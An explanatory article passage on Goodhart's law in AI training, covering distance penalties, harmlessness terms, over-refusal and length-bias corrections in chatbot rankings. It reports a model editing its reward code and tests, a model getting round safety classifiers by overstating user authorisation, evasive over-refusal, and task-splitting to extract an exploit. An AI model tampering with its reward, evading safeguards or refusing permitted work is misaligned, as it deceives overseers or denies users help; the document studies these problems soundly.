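With a standard normal error, the same 0.02 nats can shift the average error by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar bound for light-tailed distributions in general. If G and the error are independent and light-tailed, and G has no upper bound, the average G can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

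The theorem shows that bad policies exist within any budget, but not that training will reach them. The authors think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They also used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 responses from a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one ambiguous case was still consistent with light tails.

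They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while diverging from the original policy by 13.35 nats. They found nothing in these two models that resembled the example above, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out a rare, enormous error.

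Light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are related, and that whatever earns a response an undeserved high score may also make it worse. They show with a small example that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not sufficient for safety. Suppose G is standard normal, and the reward model makes large random errors on responses within one standard deviation of the average but scores all others perfectly. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with lucky errors, so however strict the selection, the average G ends up no higher than one standard deviation above the mean.

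### Benign, weak and strong forms

The tail of the error also matters when a designer simply selects the cases with the highest M. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens for several distributions when the error is independent of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption. A power-law tail, such as the 1/t² in the earlier example, is one kind of heavy tail.

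| Goal G | Error | Average G as selection on M tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of G | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of G | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent of G | Rises, then falls back to its starting level |
| Exponential, with a minimum of 0 | Power law, larger when G is low | Ends at the minimum |

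In the third row, again with the 1/t² error, G averages 0.50 without selection, 0.61 when the top half by M is kept, and 0.52 when only the top 1 per cent is kept. Very high scores come almost entirely from the error, so strict selection is nearly random with respect to G.

The two papers define weak and strong Goodhart differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak when further optimisation is useless, as in the second row, and strong when it does harm, as in the third. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases like the fourth row, where G ends at its minimum, and count the third as weak because G only stays below its maximum. They call the first row benign because G keeps improving, even though the correlation between M and G fades towards zero among the cases that survive selection.

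A high overall correlation between M and G is weak protection against power-law errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that at a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about half of the candidates may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the threshold is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These are rules of thumb, and in one of their examples, where G also followed a power law, harm began only under much stricter selection.

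They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. M and G had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate settings, but the setting with the highest M scored 986 on G, and the best available setting scored 56,539.

### Other ways to limit distance

The KL penalty fails in the heavy-tailed example because it takes the logarithm of a billionfold increase in probability. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead, which averages the ratio of new to old probability and subtracts 1. The change that had a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a χ² divergence of about one million. A quantity's average can move by at most its original standard deviation times the square root of χ², so if that standard deviation is finite, limiting χ² limits the shift even when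 the tail is heavy. The 1/t² error has an infinite standard deviation, so this bound does not limit its shift.

The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to compare how often each policy ends up in each situation, a quantity known as its occupancy measure. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes almost the same actions as the original policy, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, because no later situations follow from it.

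If M and G have a correlation of r under the starting policy, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, then the paper's theorem guarantees

gain in G ≥ (1/r) × [gain in M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

A designer who gets the right-hand side above zero knows that G has improved, even without measuring it. The researchers compared several penalties in simulated tasks, and the table shows the median true reward at each penalty's best setting. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

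| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy gave much worse results than not training. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which let traffic already on the motorway move freely. The occupancy penalty made its biggest difference in glucose control, where the usual KL penalty gave no improvement. For the chatbot, the χ² penalty outperformed the KL penalty by less than the variation between training runs. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true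 reward, which a real designer could not do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid that step. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the starting policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The resulting objective is the proxy reward minus a modified χ² penalty, so optimizing for the worst case also produces a distance term.

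Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The improvement in worst-case returns is less impressive because their method directly optimises them. The designer still has to guess the correlation, and the researchers know of no principled way to choose it. In situations that the starting policy never reaches, the correlation gives no information and the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. The researchers excluded runs that entered such situations from the evaluation and reported separately how often this happened.

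Quantilisation limits the ratio directly. Garrabrant suggested it as a remedy, and Laidlaw and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Taylor. A quantiliser chooses at random from the top fraction q of the starting policy's responses, so no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely. With q at 0.01, the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster can rise to at most one in 10,000. The KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, more than 200 times that of the policy in the heavy-tailed example, yet the quantiliser is far safer against rare disasters. However, it usually doesn't choose the best response, even when M is entirely accurate.

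### What an ethics or intent term would need

A distance term restricts all departures from the starting policy, so it can protect the designer without identifying which departures are bad, but it also limits good ones. How much improvement is lost depends on how far the better policies are from the starting policy. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² occupancy penalty still allowed about 85 per cent of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it allowed only 11 per cent. A distance term also preserves the faults of the starting policy, so a model that begins by giving dishonest answers can stay close to that policy and keep giving them.

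An ethics or intent term could in principle do better, since it could approve one unusual response and reject another that is equally far from the starting point. But it would have to score unusual responses accurately, and these are by definition rare in the data. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of harmful response once in a million times. A set of 100,000 labelled pairs contains 200,000 responses, so the chance that it includes any of that kind is about 18 per cent. If training then makes such responses common, the ethics term's score for them is an extrapolation, just as the reward model's is.

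The scale of the secondary term also matters. An ethics score that runs from 0 to 10, with λ at 1, can take at most 10 points from a response that the proxy overrates by a million. Kwa and colleagues note that capping M instead would rule out the catastrophic case, but that a cap can itself misstate the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

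Another approach is to reduce the reward where uncertainty is high. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does this wherever several value estimates disagree or annotators give inconsistent ratings. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in simple simulated tasks with simulated annotators. It assumes that large reward errors occur only where uncertainty is high. If all the estimates are too high for the same unusual response, they will agree, and the method will barely reduce the reward.

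Prior knowledge about what matters can also help, provided it is correct. In one version of their method, Liu and colleagues gave the algorithm the features that the true reward depended on, such as speed and acceleration in traffic, but not their weights. This version did best against worst-case rewards built from those features. Its advantage shrank when the evaluation included features absent from training.

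Developers can also collect new labels as the policy moves, so that the data include responses that were once extreme. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit with their reinforcement-learning formula. If the developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score is higher by βd ln k than with a single reward model. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single reward model, four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. The new labels would reduce only the later decline, and the regressional shortfall in α would remain.

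## Assistants trained to be harmless as well as helpful: an ethics term in use

Since 2022, developers have trained chatbots to be harmless as well as helpful. The proxy M is a response's helpfulness score, and the ethics term S is its harmlessness score. The goal G is an assistant that gives people the help they legitimately need without helping anyone do damage. This ethics term has a long public record of both large improvements and several kinds of failure.

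### From human comparisons to a cost limit

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant of this kind, built at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and compared two responses at each step. Some asked for help with tasks such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The two qualities conflicted so much that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

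The researchers therefore trained a single reward model on both kinds. If r is its score, the objective was

C = (average r) − 0.001 × KL.

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73 per cent of comparisons. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the distance penalty reduced the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The formula has no separate λ for harmlessness, so a developer who wants to change its weight has to change the mix of comparisons and prompts.

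*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept this objective but replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's. The model compared pairs of responses using one of 16 written principles, drawn at random each time. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The final reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Before this stage, a model had criticised and rewritten its own harmful responses, and the policy had learned from the rewritten versions. Developers can therefore change the ethics term by editing a principle and generating new labels.

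A third version gives harmlessness its own model and a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model R on the first ranking and a cost model on the second, with positive costs for harmful responses. The policy had to maximise the average R while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin d at or below zero. In practice this means maximising

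C = (average R) − λ × (average cost + d),

where λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls once it is under.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse, and the two in between did worse than the adjustable λ. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose, so the model had not become safe just by refusing everything.

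The limit applies only to the average cost. If d is zero, ninety-nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +50 average −0.49, which satisfies the limit despite the one very harmful response. The method also does not guarantee that a trained model will meet even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this gap with probabilistic guarantees. The cost model is also a proxy. It classified 95.6 per cent of test responses correctly in the first round but only 84.5 per cent in the second, after the researchers had added prompts based on successful attacks.

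These methods are now mostly out of use, but their main ideas survive. OpenAI changed what its safety score measures when it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic also runs classifiers, which are separate models that check for dangerous requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and act outside the training objective. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes the same arrangement.

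### Evasive answers and stock phrases

Early in the 2022 work, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores remained in the ordinary range.

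The researchers thought harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness, because a model can score well by recognising a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that." They wanted a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of the plan. But the data contained few such thoughtful answers after the first turn, because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each step and the conversation continued from there. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, which amounts to lowering λ.

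This failure is mainly extremal. Among ordinary responses, a higher harmlessness score usually meant a better response, but the highest scores went to refusals. These scores were accurate in that refusals do no direct harm. However, the score measured only toxic language and assistance with harmful plans, and the developers also wanted an assistant that engages with difficult questions.

For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues changed the instructions to raters, asking them to choose the more thoughtful and open of two equally harmless responses. Under the new instructions, the harmlessness ratings of a model trained with the older method fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. The models trained on written principles were almost never evasive, and they were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

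Overtraining caused a different problem in these assistants. Some became too harsh, and some added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to hostile prompts. One model correctly rejected a racist claim and then told the user that they were valued exactly as they were. Reassurance is common in considerate replies to people in distress, so it is plausibly a sign of a good response. Adding it to other responses doesn't improve them, which makes this a case of causal Goodhart, made worse by too much optimisation.

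The researchers tried several remedies and judged the results by reading samples. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses and found that using all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using only one.

They also restricted the labelling model's probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, because they were usually close to 0 or 100 per cent when the model reasoned in writing before choosing. A label of 98 per cent trains the reward model towards a gap of 3.9 points between two responses, whereas a label of 60 per cent trains it towards a gap of only 0.4. Without this limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. The limit doesn't change which response is preferred in each pair, but it reduces the reward for exaggerating the qualities that made it preferred.

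### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a request that is safe to answer, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program has learned to react to "kill", a word that often accompanies harm but doesn't cause it, so this failure is also closest to causal Goodhart. Researchers test for over-refusal with collections of safe prompts that look unsafe. Jordan (2026) tested six production models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* and found the classic collections close to saturated, with little room for further improvement.

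Anthropic's September 2026 figures also show very little over-refusal. The company tested the models with clearly harmful requests and with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives percentages for the models on their own and on the Claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, model alone | Refusals of harmless requests, model alone | Harmless responses to harmful requests, Claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, Claude.ai |
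|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 0 | 99.53 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 0.09 | 98.54 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 0.59 | 99.20 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 0.01 | 99.54 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09 | 0.03 | – | – |

Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict, but the conflict is now small. For Fable 5.1, the website's instructions raise the share of harmless responses by almost five percentage points and cause about one additional refusal per 300 harmless requests.

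Fable 5.1 scored lower on its own partly because the grading was strict. Most of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to name an injection dose but then gave detailed advice on injecting more safely. Anthropic counted many such responses as failures because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

These tests leave out the separate classifiers, which now account for many refusals in biology and cybersecurity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set these classifiers cautiously and passed blocked requests to an older model. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the average at under 5 per cent of sessions. The rate was much higher in biology and cybersecurity, where the testing company Vals AI reported refusals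 on nearly 100 per cent of its questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

This is a different problem from the one with the therapy recommendations. Any cut-off on an imperfect danger score will block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and Anthropic deliberately chose to block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. A more accurate score can reduce both errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained it. The new version triggers on far fewer benign requests.

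A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests a model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology prompts and adds a separate set of 15 that a well-behaved model should refuse. The trade-off also appeared in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often.

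### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. One resembled an engineering problem and the other sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second, although the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

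This weakness exposes the model to adversarial Goodhart, because the user controls the wording the model judges. The old term covered openly malicious requests but missed dangerous information in answers to innocent-sounding ones. It also allowed no intermediate response to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications.

Yuan and colleagues redefined the term to score the response. A safety score s runs from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, and a helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. The reward is

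C = h × s.

Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score h multiplied by a safety score s. A detailed answer to a dangerous question has h = 1 and s = 0.1, general safety advice has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the advice. Responses earn helpfulness points for useful alternatives and clear explanations as well as for doing what the user asked. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. The user's intent still matters in one case, when they openly state a harmful purpose. The model should then refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

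The researchers trained one model with the old method and an otherwise matched model with the new one, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and safety advice a higher one, much as the new reward does.

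Human reviewers were a more independent test because they did not see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30 per cent.

GPT-5 also scored higher on safety than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence for the training method. In that pair, safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activities, though the researchers thought the additional failures were probably less severe.

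Scoring responses makes rewording a request less useful, but people can still divide a harmful task into harmless parts. In tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards, the firm Trajectory Labs split cybersecurity attacks into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed, such as explaining a type of vulnerability or writing a small tool. The testers did this in ten sessions and obtained a working exploit in four, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. Still, a term that scores each response separately does not account for what someone can build from several.

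### Harmlessness training where cheating pays

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of whether general good conduct prevents a specific exploit. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. In the first, the model could score well by agreeing with a user's political views. Later tasks rewarded flattery, and then altering a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. In the final task, the model had access to the code that computed its reward. The researchers kept this task out of training to see whether the earlier habits would carry over.

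The trained model changed its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent), and in seven of those it also edited the tests that could have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Retraining the model not to exploit the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training to the exploitable environments did not prevent it either.

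One likely reason is that the harmlessness score covered the wrong part of the goal. It discouraged toxic language and help with dangerous plans, but an altered checklist contains nothing offensive and endangers nobody in the conversation. Meanwhile, the flawed tasks kept rewarding the exploits. Since the final task was not part of training, harmlessness training could help there only if the model generalised from polite conversation to leaving its reward code alone. The tampering is causal Goodhart in its most direct form, like the teacher who changes the grades. The tampering rate was low and the researchers had designed the tasks to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that a model can generalise from the exploits to tampering, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

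*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) later found a similar divide in a model that had learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also lists deception and concealment among the behaviours that can develop from reward hacking and survive later safety training.

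Current models still show traces of the problem. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of pursuing a separate goal.

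## Correcting chatbot rankings for length and style: a causal adjustment

Answer length causes the same trouble as the stock reassurance in Anthropic's early assistants, and far more often. People and language models tend to choose the longer of two answers, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, call verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice. In their test set of human comparisons, people preferred the longer response in 66 per cent of pairs. An ordinary reward model matched their choice in 86.8 per cent of those pairs, but did worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response, matching their choice in only 39.3 per cent of pairs.

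Several groups have tried to remove this bias by estimating what the score would have been if the answers had been equally long.

### A correlate that does not cause quality

Some of the preference for length is reasonable, because an informative answer usually needs more words than an empty one. But raters also respond to length itself, so approval has two causes:

```
informativeness ──────────> approval
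       │                       ^
       └─────> length ─────────┘
```

Informativeness is the goal G here, and approval is the proxy M. Length has a causal effect on approval but not on informativeness. A developer who makes answers longer without adding information therefore raises M without changing G, which is causal Goodhart.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 100 are informative and 100 are thin. Eighty of the informative answers are long, and so are 20 of the thin ones. This means 80 per cent of the long answers are informative, compared with 20 per cent of the short ones, so someone choosing among these answers should pick a long one. If the developer then pads every short answer, all 200 are long but still only 100 are informative, and length no longer helps to identify them.

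Suppose also that raters approve 30 per cent of short, thin answers, that informativeness adds 40 percentage points, and that length adds 20. The padding then raises average approval from 60 to 70 per cent. Anyone who knows that length adds 20 points can subtract them from every long answer, which gives both versions of the model a score of 50.

The 20-point effect of length is hard to estimate from the original data, in which raters approved 82 per cent of the long answers and 38 per cent of the short ones. Length accounts for only 20 points of that 44-point gap. The other 24 come from informativeness, which a word count does not measure.

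### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots automatically. Each model answers 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 acts as the judge, comparing every answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. The judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could inflate a model's win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 per cent when they asked it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be concise.

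Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

P(win) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term).

The model term is the general difference in quality between the two models. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, measured in standard deviations, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to it. The tanh function levels off, so an answer ten standard deviations longer gains hardly more than one that is two standard deviations longer.

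After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero, leave the other terms as they are, and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if a model has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its predicted win rate, ignoring the instruction term, is logistic(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55 per cent. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40 per cent.

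The correction moved one version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places. Several open models trained with RLHF fell eight places, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

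The Arena's voters like long answers too, as its operators reported a few months later. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 overvalued length more than the voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected score tracks informativeness.

The corrected score was also harder to inflate by prompting. After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The range narrowed less for other models. Claude 2.1's win rate ranged from 9.2 to 24.4 per cent before the correction and from 18.2 to 30.3 per cent after it. Some of the remaining variation may be leftover bias, but the concise answers may also have omitted something useful. Asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the test can't separate their effects.

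The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that are much better than usual and about as long as the baseline's. The model then loses whenever its answers are short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent and the corrected rate was 25.9 per cent. They then penalised large values of φ, so that the regression would attribute poor performance to the model term before length, and the corrected rate fell to 12.2 per cent.

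They also compared their method with two simpler ones. "Spread" in the table is the variation in win rate across the three prompts, relative to the average win rate.

| Correction | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread | Points gained by truncating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression with length set to zero | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing the win rate by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
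| Averaging longer and shorter answers separately | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The regression does best on the bias it was designed to correct, but dividing by a function of length is more resistant to attack.

### Style control on the Chatbot Arena

On the Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets the probability that A beats B at logistic(β_A − β_B). In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four measures of style:

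P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z compares the two answers on one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists). For length, z is the difference in tokens (the word fragments that models process) divided by the total for both answers. A gap of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together from all the votes, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

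This amounts to a composite objective in which S is the negative of the style difference, except that the weights are fitted to the votes rather than chosen by the designer. Every model shares the same γ, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each. A developer who truncates one model's answers therefore has much less influence over that model's correction.

Length was the dominant style feature. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

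The effect was still visible in 2025. In Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, an automated copy of the Arena's data from 25 June 2025, style control moves a DeepSeek model from third place to sixth and an xAI model from third to seventh. The Arena's operators also tested a wider correction that accounted for each answer's emoji count and tone. They found that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

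Meta intervened on the proxy with its Llama entry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the publicly released version to the Arena and changed their rules for developers.

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched the default search ranking to the uncorrected version in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 it added terms for two more biases that it had noticed in a new source of votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Neither bias has anything to do with the quality of an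 answer, so correcting for them is much less controversial than correcting for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in the method for another ranking.

### When length is partly useful

Both methods assume that length or style never makes an answer more useful. Dubois and colleagues list comparing answers at equal length as a simplifying assumption. Li and colleagues warn that something they did not measure, such as a step-by-step explanation in answer to a reasoning question, may make an answer both longer and better.

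This can distort a ranking. In the earlier example, a regression that includes word counts but no measure of informativeness can wrongly attribute the whole 44-point gap to length. The model term does not fix this, because it captures a model's average quality, not the differences among its answers.

Suppose a second model writes in the same way as the original, but 80 per cent of its answers are informative instead of 50. Long answers make up 68 per cent of its output, and raters approve 75.6 per cent of all its answers, 15.6 points more than the original's. Information accounts for 12 of those points and length for 3.6. A correction of 44 points per long answer would remove 7.9 points, leaving a lead of 7.7, less than two thirds of the 12 points that come from information. The same correction would turn the padded model's 10-point lead into a 12-point deficit, even though that model is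 exactly as informative as the original.

Tone raises the same problem. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Arena thinks this reflects users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them, for whom the harsh tone is part of what they wanted. A correction that subtracts the average effect of tone will be wrong for them and for anyone who asks for a cheerful birthday message.

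In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that checks answers directly for factual errors. Arena now describes rewarding style as "not an incorrect thing to do", since good communication matters in a chatbot, but says it is more worried that a stylish answer may hide errors. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had earlier reported a worrying bias in how people and language models rated answers containing factual errors. In the new ranking, software extracts the factual claims from each answer, search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. Arena then fits a single rating for each model to the human votes and the factual comparisons together, giving the factual comparisons a weight of 25 per cent.

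Factuality is a secondary term of the same kind as the integrity test in hiring. It has only a weak positive correlation with human preference, so it adds information that the votes mostly lack. As its weight increases, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models tend to rise or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models tend to fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Earlier Claude models had risen under style control in 2024 and 2025. Although the models differ, the contrast is a reason not to treat a plain style as evidence of accuracy.

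A model can exploit the new term by making no checkable claims, since it then can never lose on factuality. Arena relies on the human votes to penalise such answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* gives this as a reason not to rank on facts alone, noting that an answer with no claims can be "perfectly factual" and "completely useless".

### Reward models trained to ignore length

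Correcting a ranking leaves the answers unchanged, but during training a reward model's bias towards length changes the answers the policy produces. The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty per token from the reward. Chen and colleagues got better policies this way, but a fixed penalty can remove only a linear relation between reward and length, and that relation can change as training changes the policy.

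ODIN corrects the proxy before training the policy. The reward model produces two scores from the same internal representation and is trained so that their sum predicts people's preferences. Additional training terms push one score to correlate with length and the other to have no correlation with it. ODIN then discards the length score and trains the policy on the other one.

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. Policies trained with ODIN also did better in GPT-4's comparisons than policies of similar average length trained with the ordinary reward model. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's responses when they compared policies matched for length.

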